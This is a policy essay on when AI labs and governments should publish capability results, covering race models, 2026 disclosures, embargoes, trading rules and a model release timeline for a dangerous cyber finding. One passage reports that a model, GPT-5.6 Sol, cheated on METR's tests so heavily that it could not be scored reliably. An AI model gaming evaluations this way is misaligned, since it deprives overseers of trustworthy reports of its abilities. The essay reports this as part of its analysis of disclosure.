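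Publishing capability results makes a close race more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. Suppose two labs have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, and enmity is 1. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both publish, the leader sees that its rival could abandon all caution and score 0.8, so it cuts its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead. If the rival's capability had been 0.3, the leader could have raised its safety level to 0.7.

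Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall probability of disaster.

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 1.5, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 1.5, e = 0.5 | Two teams, µ = 4, e = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1.5, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% | 8% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% | 23% | 75% |

The paper's best-known conclusion is that information increases the danger, and in all four columns the risk rises when teams learn their own capability. But a real lab already has a fair idea of what its own models can do, so its decision about publishing is between the second and third rows. Comparing those rows, publishing slightly reduces the risk when enmity is low, nearly triples it when skill matters most, and makes almost no difference with five teams, which is about the number of leading American labs.

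The model also leaves out many of the effects of publishing a result. In the model, a team can't learn a technique from a rival or learn that something is possible, and there are no customers, investors or governments.

### When a small lead decides little

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. Two states compete, each with a score $k$ equal to capability minus safety, and the first wins with probability

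$$\Pr(1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_1}}{e^{m k_1} + e^{m k_2}}$$

Decisiveness, $m$, measures how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at $m=1$, 65% at $m=6$ and 99% at $m=50$.

Armstrong and colleagues found that publishing could make a race safer when enmity was low. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that it can do so even between bitter rivals, as long as the race is uncertain enough. In their worked example with strong enmity, publishing is more dangerous than secrecy only when $m$, which is higher in less uncertain races, is above 6. Below that, publishing makes the race safer because cutting corners gains little and a state that sees it is far behind has less reason to compete.

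Two Cold War cases illustrate how disclosure can affect a rival's response. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite publicly in October 1957. The Americans saw that they were close behind and launched their own about four months later. With long-range missiles, the Soviets boasted but showed little. The US Air Force privately estimated that they would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States built its own in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Hand-picked cases don't test a theory, but the missile case suggests that hints and boasts can be worse than an accurate figure.

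Decisiveness is hard to measure for AI. Investors expect the lead among the big labs to keep changing hands, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). If they are right, $m$ is low for ordinary launches and publishing test scores is fairly safe. But $m$ would be much higher if one lab's models began improving themselves so fast that nobody could catch up.

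Two newer studies point in different directions on secrecy. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, and found that falling behind pushed them toward the unsafe choice. That is a reason not to tell a lab how far behind it is. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of disaster and repeatedly decide how fast to advance. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to sustain a slower pace. So secrecy may help when labs are simply racing, but hurt once they are trying to hold each other to a slowdown.

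### Christiano's argument for sharing

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, took a more favourable view of publishing, based on who learns what from it. He wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) in support of ARC Evals, the testing team that later became METR. He put the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the harm from speeding up AI, but called that ratio a wild guess.

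One argument for publishing evaluations is that people who build language models already have a good sense of what the models can do, so mostly outsiders learn from a published evaluation. The builders are also spending about as fast as they can, while clear evidence strongly affects governments and lab policies.

He also thinks that speeding up progress now slows it somewhat later, because early investment uses up easy gains. For work on AI agents, he guessed that a day's speed-up now would lead to half a day's slowdown later, and that a day later is worth about two now. On those figures, the later half day makes up for the day lost now, before counting any benefit from a better-informed public. He expected the value of a day of policy work to rise even more.

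One of his supporting claims has not held up well. In 2023 he thought agents could become about as useful as people before any serious reward hacking (cheating to get a good score). But by June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was cheating so much in METR's tests that METR could not score it reliably. This weakens his case for being relaxed about faster agents. It also strengthens the case for publishing evaluations, because outsiders needed to know about the cheating.

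The claim that rivals learn little has a mixed record.

### What moved rivals in September 2026

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time, settling one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI began the effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that others had solved two of the problems. Altman said the rumours concerned Anthropic's models, and "We were curious if ours could do it too." OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the problem and spent millions of dollars.

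Neither race model covers this case well. OpenAI needed only a rumour that a solution might be within reach, not Anthropic's method or a test score. Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who had been working on related problems with the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge, asked whether OpenAI had followed a direction it had learned of from their work. OpenAI denied looking at their data, and Altman said the approaches appeared different. Publishing a partial result early would at least have given the pair a dated claim to it.

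The announcement also gave rivals new information, because OpenAI described the internal model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which it had launched five days earlier.

Anthropic's response to Astra itself is closer to what the race models describe. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down. A week later three people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum. Astra had taken about 13% of the business spending on AI that the payments company Ramp tracks, compared with about 8% for Claude Fable. Shortly before Anthropic sold shares, some investors were asking whether it was losing its lead.

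OpenAI, a close rival, had pulled ahead, and Anthropic considered responding. But nothing in the report shows that Anthropic cut its tests short, and one source said that a safety evaluation was part of the decision. The next models in the Fable and Mythos line came out on 9 November, 67 days after Astra. Investors were worried about lost sales, which would have been visible even if OpenAI had published no scores, so a rule about capability results would remove little of this pressure.

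At the end of November, Anthropic instead delayed its next training run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei's essay also disclosed that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which is probably what CNN meant by a pause in releases. According to a footnote, smaller-scale research would continue and make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. This resembles Christiano's arithmetic in reverse, since part of the time gained is lost again. Rivals also learn from a public delay that the gap has narrowed, and in both race models a narrow gap is the dangerous case when rivals are hostile and small leads matter.

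### Ten days with a refutation

The 3-SAT problem asks whether any setting of $n$ on-off switches meets a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps, and under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, no method could avoid this kind of exponential growth. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) went online late that evening, San Francisco time. According to the paper, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, with 14 million tokens of output and no human input.

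Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 16 October as well, but links no source for that date. If the date is right, both labs had the same result for ten days and neither could claim sole credit for it.

The papers improved during the ten days. Novaknown relays a report in *Science* that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent 10 days rewriting it. Anthropic's researchers also worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes asking outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand new results and advise on how to release them. For this result, OpenAI recruited Ryan Williams of MIT, who brought in Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, the two people who had proposed the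 hypothesis.

The public lost very little from the delay. With the unknown constant in the exponent set to 1, the new method is faster than trying every setting of a sizeable puzzle only above about 65,000 switches, and no computer could finish a puzzle that large either way. So there was nothing to patch and no obvious share to trade. Researchers did lose something. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume the hypothesis or a stronger one, and anyone writing another that October was wasting effort. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in a blog post that others had posted simpler proofs within days, so an earlier release would have led to those proofs sooner too.

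The labs risked losing credit. When a lab says afterwards that it had a proof by a certain date, others have only its word for it, and if OpenAI had published on 17 October, few people would have given Anthropic's claim equal weight. A lab can protect itself by posting a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that fixes the file's contents without revealing them, on the day it has the proof. But if the lab also says what the file is about, it gives rivals the same cue that led OpenAI to work on Navier–Stokes. A rival who knew that the hypothesis was false might have needed little else, since fourteen million tokens would cost $840 at the $60 per million that OpenAI once charged for o1-preview, not counting failed attempts.

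A ten-day delay looks about right for a harmless theorem, but it would be harder to defend for a result that people need in order to protect themselves.

### Training figures as a signal

Test scores describe a finished model, whereas pretraining loss shows how fast a lab is moving underneath. A base model assigns a probability $p_i$ to each actual next token in a text it has never seen. Averaging over $N$ tokens gives the loss, or log-perplexity:

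$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

On Sunday 22 November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from its own code. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but argued that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Two days later Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls about as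 much in nine months as it previously did in five years. The steeper line uses only those of the 13 models that came after the break, so the exact multiple could easily change.

Before this chart, outsiders had no comparable measure of OpenAI's acceleration, which supports Christiano's claim that outsiders learn the most. A rival reading the chart would also see that OpenAI had found something that works.

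On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. The limits would move over time, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested perplexity as the measure. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

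There is good evidence for the objection to limiting only pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The limit would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

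In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). If that holds for the closed labs, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Kaplan is therefore right that some progress would get around a cap, but the cap might still delay progress a good deal. Labs would also put more effort into the stages the cap didn't cover, so the real slowdown would probably be smaller.

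### Posting in public or swapping in private

Labs could instead exchange such figures privately under an agreement. Two labs' figures are hard to compare unless both test on the same text, and no outsider can repeat OpenAI's test because it measured its models on its own code. A neutral body could solve this by holding one test text for all labs. Private exchange would also let each lab question the other's method in detail.

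A private exchange between labs would inform only the people most likely to race on the information, leaving out officials, METR and investors. Staff at each lab would hold inside information about a competitor, and in Anthropic's case about a listed stock. Competition lawyers would also worry, because rivals who share production plans can end up limiting output at customers' expense.

Public posting has so far been faster than private exchange. Anthropic answered OpenAI's figures within 12 days, with no agreement in place. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing despite the real disadvantage to itself, and quoted the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as saying this was more than Anthropic had done. Such comparisons put pressure on the other lab, and a private exchange would remove that pressure. For loss figures, public posting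 looks better for measurement, provided an outside body checks the numbers.

Neither sharing capability figures nor hiding them is safe without limits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two hostile labs are in the worst position when they share figures and find that they are level. If they have also agreed when to stop, each can use the figures to check whether the other is keeping the agreement. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model cannot do this when capabilities are hidden.

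### How fast governments react

Officials sometimes act within days, but careful testing takes much longer.

| What became known | Official action | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority orders a block on DeepSeek, 30 January | 10 days |
| DeepSeek R1, 20 January 2025 | US government publishes an evaluation of R1 and later DeepSeek models, 30 September | 253 days |
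| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 | Executive order on early government access, 2 June | 56 days |
| Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | Export controls, 12 June | 3 days |

The dates don't prove that each result caused the action beside it. Italy acted over personal data, and the White House had reasons for its order besides Mythos Preview. In each of the quick responses, though, an authority used a power it already had, before anyone had finished assessing the finding. The June 2026 order took eight weeks because it set up something new.

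Officials, too, have sometimes acted without waiting for publication. They restricted Fable 5 after learning of a report by Amazon's researchers, and they asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 before the public had seen it. Christiano's argument about policy therefore applies best to those who get no private briefings, such as legislators, state governments and most foreign governments. Without published results, they depend on what labs or the White House chooses to share.

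### Agencies that test foreign models

Governments publish capability results too. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for tests of Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, released its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September. R1 was eight months old when the report appeared, but V3.1, the newest model tested, had been out for only 40 days. DeepSeek had released V3.1's successor the day before.

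CAISI found that the DeepSeek models trailed American ones, particularly in software and cyber tasks. With a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to defeat safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came sooner after release, within about two months of the model's launch in November 2025. Both evaluations came after any first market reaction.

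The Commerce Department also administers export controls on chips and promotes American technology abroad, so it gains if Chinese models look weak. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, said in the announcement that the report showed "American AI dominates".

An agency can be reliable even if it belongs to a department with interests. Traders rely on NASS's crop estimates even though NASS is part of the Department of Agriculture, which exists partly to help farmers. NASS's procedure keeps the Secretary from influencing the date or content of a crop report. By contrast, CAISI's results came with a verdict from Lutnick, and CAISI chooses which models to test, which American models to compare them with, and when to publish.

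These protections depend on politicians respecting them. On 1 August 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after a weak jobs report.

Anyone can check an evaluation of an open-weight model by downloading the model and repeating the tests, which isn't possible with a jobs report. METR, which has no export policy to defend, had judged in mid-2025 that DeepSeek's models were roughly level with American ones from late 2024. That supports CAISI's finding of a gap, but it doesn't settle whether CAISI chose fair questions, for instance in its tests of how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives.

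### Elections, votes and summits

A fixed calendar protects an agency most when a result is awkward. On 1 November 2024, four days before the presidential election, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the economy had added only 12,000 jobs in October, a month disrupted by hurricanes and strikes. The figure was bad for the party in power, but the bureau had set the release date long before, so only a delay would have been a political act.

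Findings that don't follow a release schedule are harder to time around an election. On 28 October 2016, 11 days before the US presidential election, FBI director James Comey told Congress that the bureau was looking at newly found emails connected with Hillary Clinton. On 6 November he wrote that they had changed nothing. For nine days, voters could react to the announcement without knowing whether the emails mattered. A government institute would put voters in the same position if it announced an alarming but unconfirmed result about a lab's model in the last week of a campaign. But withholding a confirmed danger until after the vote would be worse, since people could be hurt in the meantime.

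In 2026 several AI announcements fell close to the midterm elections of 3 November. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their refutations on 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 four days later. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic might move its listing past the elections, although two sources expected the elections to have little effect on the offering. No public evidence shows that either lab chose a launch date for political reasons, but neither announced its dates early enough to rule that out.

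A pending vote on a bill gives a lab a more direct motive to time its results. A lab that opposes a safety law would gain by holding back a worrying result until after the vote, and one that supports the law would gain by publishing it shortly before. Outsiders would find either hard to detect, because the lab can always say the timing depended on how long its tests took.

Summits cause a different problem by setting deadlines. Work on the first International AI Safety Report stopped on 5 December 2024 so that it could appear before the Paris summit in February. On 20 December OpenAI announced the test scores of its o3 model, a large jump, and the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had to add a note about them at the front. DeepSeek published R1 nine days before the report came out. The report gave delegates in Paris a careful account of the field two months earlier, but much of their conversation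 was about R1, which it did not cover.

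## What release rules would fit AI results?

An agency publishes a crop forecast as one number, on a date set long before it knows the result, and gains nothing whether the number is high or low. AI results differ on all three points, so a lab can't simply copy the rules that protect corn estimates or interest-rate decisions.

Nobody can predict in January which week a model will become able to break into a well-defended network. AI results are also harder to check than crop forecasts. Each autumn's harvest shows how accurate the August corn forecast was, but no later event tests a score in the same way. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) add that models become too capable for the tests to measure, that nobody reports the uncertainty in results, and that systems change between measurements.

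A lab has a stake in the results it publishes, and the same score can both help and hurt the lab. A high score on a hacking test helps it sell the model to security firms, but also makes the government more likely to restrict the model.

Some AI results are dangerous in themselves. A leaked attack method could be used to shut down a hospital, a more serious harm than a speculator getting rich from a leaked corn estimate. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI testing with the work of FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices US brokers under SEC supervision, and note that no FINRA examination has produced a finding that was itself a national security asset.

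An AI announcement also changes what rivals do next, whereas a crop forecast doesn't change the size of the crop. And the lab can move the date of the launch that people are betting on.

### Which borrowed rules still work

| Borrowed rule | Does it transfer? | Use for AI results |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | In part | Training figures, regular risk reports and government evaluations |
| Lockup | Not at all inside a lab | An outside tester's final scoring session, at most |
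| Blackout | In part | A permanent ban on hints about unreleased models, with safety warnings exempt |
| Simultaneous release | Whole, for anyone who might trade | One minute of release for all investors; people who must fix something hear earlier |
| Trading ban | Whole, and it needs to be wider | Other companies' securities, cryptocurrencies, bets and the lab's own investments |

A lockup fails for a lab's own results because its staff have usually been using the model for weeks, but an outside tester could still use one. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, a July 2026 essay by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposes a standards body that would eventually write its own held-out tests, with questions the labs have never seen. The body could score a model overnight in a sealed room and publish the result in the morning. The lab would have a rough idea of the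 score from its own runs, but nobody could trade on the official score before it was published.

AI labs can adapt the release calendar. A lab can't schedule a dangerous finding, but it can set a deadline that runs from the day it confirms one, and it can commit to a publication date before it has the final results.

### How long each kind of result can wait

Delaying the release of a result is justified only while someone needs the time to do something, such as patch a browser or repeat a test. The delay should be easy to shorten and hard to extend, because almost everyone who wants a longer one stands to gain from it.

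A lab can publish a conclusion while holding back the method, and several recent proposals separate the two. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets out four levels of disclosure. At the most restrictive, researchers publish the existence of a result and their reason for withholding it, and release the material later. Nguyen and colleagues want public ratings, findings that only the lab sees, and classified details of capabilities. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry association, has three tiers for reporting tests of biological risk.

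The table applies this to the six kinds of result. L marks existing law, P marks existing practice, R marks a published proposal, and I marks an inference from the cases of 2025 and 2026.

| Kind of result | Who learns first | Longest justified hold | Hour and channel | Trading limits | Who may change the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine score or training figure | Lab staff (P) | Scores until launch; training figures until the next quarterly date (I) | 7 a.m. New York time, on a page the lab has named in advance (I) | Staff sell shares only under preset plans (I); no bets on inside knowledge (P) | The lab (P) |
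| Dangerous capability | Government testers, then outside evaluators (P) | 30 days for the conclusion (I); the method as long as it is dangerous (R) | 7 a.m., with system card and securities filing together (I) | Nobody briefed may trade the lab's shares (L) or any other security (I) | Testers may shorten it; one extension if the evaluator agrees (I) |
| Flaw in software or a cipher | The software's maker (P) | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are using it (P) | When the fix ships (P) | The maker's staff may not trade its shares (L); nor may the lab (I) | Maker and finder together (P) |
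| Safety incident | The victims (P), then state or EU authorities (L) | One week for the fact, four for a full account (I) | Any hour, once the text is accurate (I) | Staff stop trading when the lab learns of it (I) | Authorities, if victims are still exposed (I) |
| Decision to delay or cancel | The board, and suppliers who must rearrange their work (I) | Until the next market opening (I), though US law allows longer (L) | Before 9:30 a.m., on Form 8-K (I) | Staff and suppliers may not trade on it (L) | Nobody (I) |
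| Government evaluation | The lab, for a week of fact-checking (I) | Until the agency's next scheduled date (I) | A preannounced date, before the market opens (I) | Federal officials may not trade or bet on it (L) | A career official, in writing (I) |

The 30 days for a dangerous capability is the least certain entry. OpenAI and Anthropic each took longer in 2026, holding a major cyber finding for about five or six weeks. The June executive order also uses 30 days, but that figure came out of bargaining. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, the rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. Nobody has shown that 30 is the best number, but it gives testers about as long as METR had with GPT-5, and a longer hold lets more people learn the result before its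 release.

A cipher usually has no maker to warn, so the 90-day wait doesn't apply and the lab should publish the conclusion as soon as it can name the affected systems.

Published proposals cover testing in much more detail than publication. The White House order calls for confidentiality and "insider-risk" protection when labs give the government a model, but has no rule on when anyone should publish a result. Neither Hassabis nor Nguyen and colleagues discuss what time of day to release results or who may trade beforehand. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, lists what a lab should publish (test summaries, regular risk reports and an independent evaluator's review) but not when.

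*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report the consequences of AI for their operations, customers or finances, rather than abstract measures of capability. This would work well for safety incidents and delayed models, but not for dangerous capabilities, because people need to hear of a danger before it has had any consequences.

### Why defenders should go first

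Giving only some companies early access to a model gives them a commercial advantage, so labs need a good reason to do it. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer one in *The Oracle's Gambit*, which analyzes a game where a lab chooses how long only defenders can use a new model.

Defenders and attackers then race over each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. Suppose each step of finding, writing or testing has a 25% chance of success per round with the old model and 50% with the new one, and shipping takes one round. The average times are then as follows.

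| Who has the new model | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13 rounds | 8 rounds |
| Both sides | 7 rounds | 4 rounds |
| Defender only | 7 rounds | 8 rounds |

These rates are invented to show how the mechanism works. Giving both sides a better model speeds up the race without changing who wins. Landolt and colleagues reach the same conclusion in the full game, where releasing to both sides at once doesn't help defenders and can leave them worse off.

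Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of what attackers and defenders can do from a panel of language models, which is weak evidence. Their result also depends on attackers staying a generation behind during the defenders' head start, which stops being true once anyone publishes an equally good open-weight model. They do cite one real case consistent with their result, in which Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 Firefox flaws before the model's public release.

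The time needed to turn a published patch into a working exploit has reportedly dropped from days or weeks to hours. So withholding details for the usual extra 30 days after a fix protects users less than it used to, and installing the fix quickly matters more.

### A strong cyber score, from day −30 to day +1

Suppose a publicly traded American lab has an unreleased model that finds unknown flaws in most of the systems the lab tests it on and writes working exploits for them. The lab confirms the model's score on a Monday and sets publication for the Wednesday 30 days later, which is day 0. It will publish the score that day and give more vetted defenders access. The public will get a version with safeguards some weeks later.

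| Day | Who learns what | Duties that attach |
|---|---|---|
| −30 (Monday) | The chief executive, the head of safety, the top lawyer and the board's safety committee learn the score. They put day 0 in writing. | Staff who can use the model stop trading except under preset plans (I). The lab suspends share sales and buybacks, or discloses the score first (L). |
| −30 | Federal testers get the model. | The order's confidentiality and insider-risk terms (P); the STOCK Act, and the Eddie Murphy rule for futures and swaps (L). |
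| −28 | An outside evaluator gets the model. | A promise of secrecy (P) and a promise not to trade (I). The evaluator may publish its conclusion on day 0 (I). |
| −26 onwards | Makers of affected software get reports of their own flaws, without the score. | A 90-day clock for each flaw (P). Their staff may not trade their employer's shares on the news (L). |
| −9 (Monday) | About ten defenders get the model. | A written promise of secrecy, which keeps the briefing within Regulation FD (L), and one not to trade (I). |
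| −1, 4:30 p.m. | Reporters get the summary and system card. | An embargo until 7 a.m. (P). Trading on it can be fraud (L). |
| 0, 6:45 a.m. | Nasdaq's market surveillance staff hear what is coming. | At least ten minutes' notice under exchange rules (L). |
| 0, 7:00 a.m. | Everyone else gets the summary, the system card, a Form 8-K and the evaluator's statement. | Nothing in them may mislead investors (L). California requires a summary of risks by the time a new model is released (L). |
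| +1 (Thursday) | The evaluator publishes its full report. Staff may trade again once the market has had a full day. | Corrections go out through the same channels as the score (I). |

The executive order's 30 days end when other trusted partners get the model, not at the public launch. In this timeline, the federal testers get the model only 21 days before the ten defenders do. If the testers want all 30 days, the defenders have to wait until day 0.

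Software makers learn early about the flaws in their own products but not the model's score, so they can start repairs without learning that a new model might ruin half the security industry. The ten defenders do learn this, so they get nine days' notice instead of four weeks.

A lab's own staff hold most of the inside knowledge about an unreleased model. Suppose 4,000 staff can use the model for 30 days before release, which gives them 120,000 person-days of access. If 40 federal testers have 30 days, 10 evaluators have 28, 100 people at partner organisations have 9, and 20 reporters have less than one, these outsiders have about 2,400 person-days between them, or 2% of the staff figure. A lab that negotiates hard over its evaluators' secrecy but lets all its staff use the model and trade freely has its priorities wrong.

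### Four shocks

Suppose a rival lab announces a similar score first, on day −12. If the rival has published only the score, attackers still don't have such a model, so the defenders' head start is as useful as before. The lab can publish its own score the next morning, but it should keep the testing schedule. If the rival has released a comparable model to everybody, attackers are no longer a generation behind, and the ten defenders should get access that day. In both cases the evaluator's work continues, though the lab will face commercial pressure to launch early and call the testing finished.

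The score might leak, with a website correctly reporting it at 6 p.m. on day −8. In that case the lab confirms it and, before trading opens the next morning, publishes the statement it wrote on day −30, with the range of uncertainty, since leaks tend to include only the most dramatic figure. The trading stop continues, and now covers cryptocurrencies and prediction markets if it didn't already. The defenders' dates don't change. If a rumoured score is wrong, the lab says "no comment", as it would to any other rumour.

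Testers might find that a model is more dangerous than the lab thought. Suppose that on day −7 federal testers get it to break into a power plant's control system with no human help. The lab should postpone the model's wider release but still publish its conclusion on the original date. If every new finding restarted the 30-day clock, as the lab will naturally want, results about the most dangerous models would be withheld the longest. The lab announces before the next market opening that it has delayed wider access, and on day 0 it publishes that the risk reached a higher level than it first measured, without explaining how. Attackers would learn that such a thing is possible, which is a real drawback. If the evaluator agrees that publishing on day 0 would be too dangerous, the lab gets a single extension of up to 30 days and publicly discloses the extension when it ends.

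An official might ask a lab to delay a release until after a vote. Suppose Congress will vote on an AI bill on day +6, and on day −5 someone at the White House suggests that the following week would be better. A genuine security reason, such as an unpatched flaw in a named system, could justify a few extra days, but a vote can't. The lab should ask for the request in writing, record it and publish on time. At NASS, the Secretary of Agriculture signs the crop report before seeing its contents, so politicians have no chance to ask for another date.

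That rule is hard to follow in practice. The June order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance, but OpenAI still complied when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. The best protection is for someone outside the lab to have the result already, so the evaluator needs a right to publish its conclusion on day 0 whatever the lab decides. That right also protects against the opposite request, to publish an alarming result just before the vote.

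### What critics could say

Embargoes can hide danger by giving a lab a respectable reason to say nothing, and labs have left themselves wide discretion over what to disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one lab's promise about models that pose a serious unmitigated risk: "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities". That lab's framework contains no commitment to publish evaluation reports on released models.

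*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a useful safeguard for when a lab uses its right to block an evaluator's findings. The evaluator would still disclose the purpose and dates of the work, so readers would know that an evaluation had taken place and that the lab had objected. In METR's pilot earlier in 2026, a company could have withdrawn without anyone announcing it. Still, none of these rules would expose a lab that confirms a danger and tells no outsider, so only its own staff could reveal it.

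A second complaint, that every briefing creates insiders, is true, and betting makes the problem worse. The law firm Pillsbury cites a study in which monthly trading on prediction markets grew from under $100 million to over $13 billion. Semafor asked more than 100 businesses, including law firms and banks, and found that few had explicit rules on these markets. Labs can limit the problem by briefing fewer people for less time and getting each of them to promise not to trade. Insider trades cost other traders money, but an unpatched flaw could do far more damage, so briefings are worth the risk for dangerous findings. They mostly aren't for routine scores, which a lab could publish without telling any customer or reporter beforehand.

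Staged release is also good advertising, because calling a product too dangerous for the public makes it sound powerful, and a day's embargo lets the lab shape the first stories. The Fable 5 shutdown suggests a partial remedy, since it later emerged that weaker models could do much the same. A lab that publishes a danger score should also publish the scores of older and freely available models on the same test. If a two-year-old model scores 80% as high, readers can judge for themselves how much the new result matters. The evaluator should publish its statement at the same time as the lab, so that reporters don't have to write their first stories from the lab's account alone.

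Small labs and open-weight developers have the strongest grievance. Thirty days of testing is a nuisance for OpenAI but could cost a start-up a quarter's income. Smaller developers also know less about what the government expects. On 4 August the administration reviewed its new framework for testing frontier models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other large companies at the White House, and Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the National Security Agency's dual role in setting the secret threshold and deciding which models meet it, and the lack of public criteria for becoming a "trusted partner". Small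 companies can't plan for a threshold or criteria they haven't been shown.

Proposals for AI rules usually exempt small labs. Anthropic would apply its rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Hassabis would instead exempt any model that scores below set thresholds on a group of tests. His approach looks better for release rules, because a cheap model with a strong hacking score is as dangerous as an expensive one. But it requires a test that any developer can run, and the current federal test is classified.

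An open-weight developer can't withdraw a model after publishing it, so it has more reason than other developers to give defenders a few weeks before release. It could do so without giving up openness. But several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese labs, which American rules don't bind. If only American developers wait, they lose customers and defenders gain less.

### Who should run the clock

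A lab's own policy is the quickest to set up because the lab needs nobody's consent, but the lab can also drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A published policy has some force for a listed company, because investors can complain that a broken promise misled them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) therefore advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. That is sound advice for a client, but if every lab follows it, the published policies will be vague. A lab should at least commit to the parts that are easy to keep, such as the hour of release, the trading ban and the end date of each hold.

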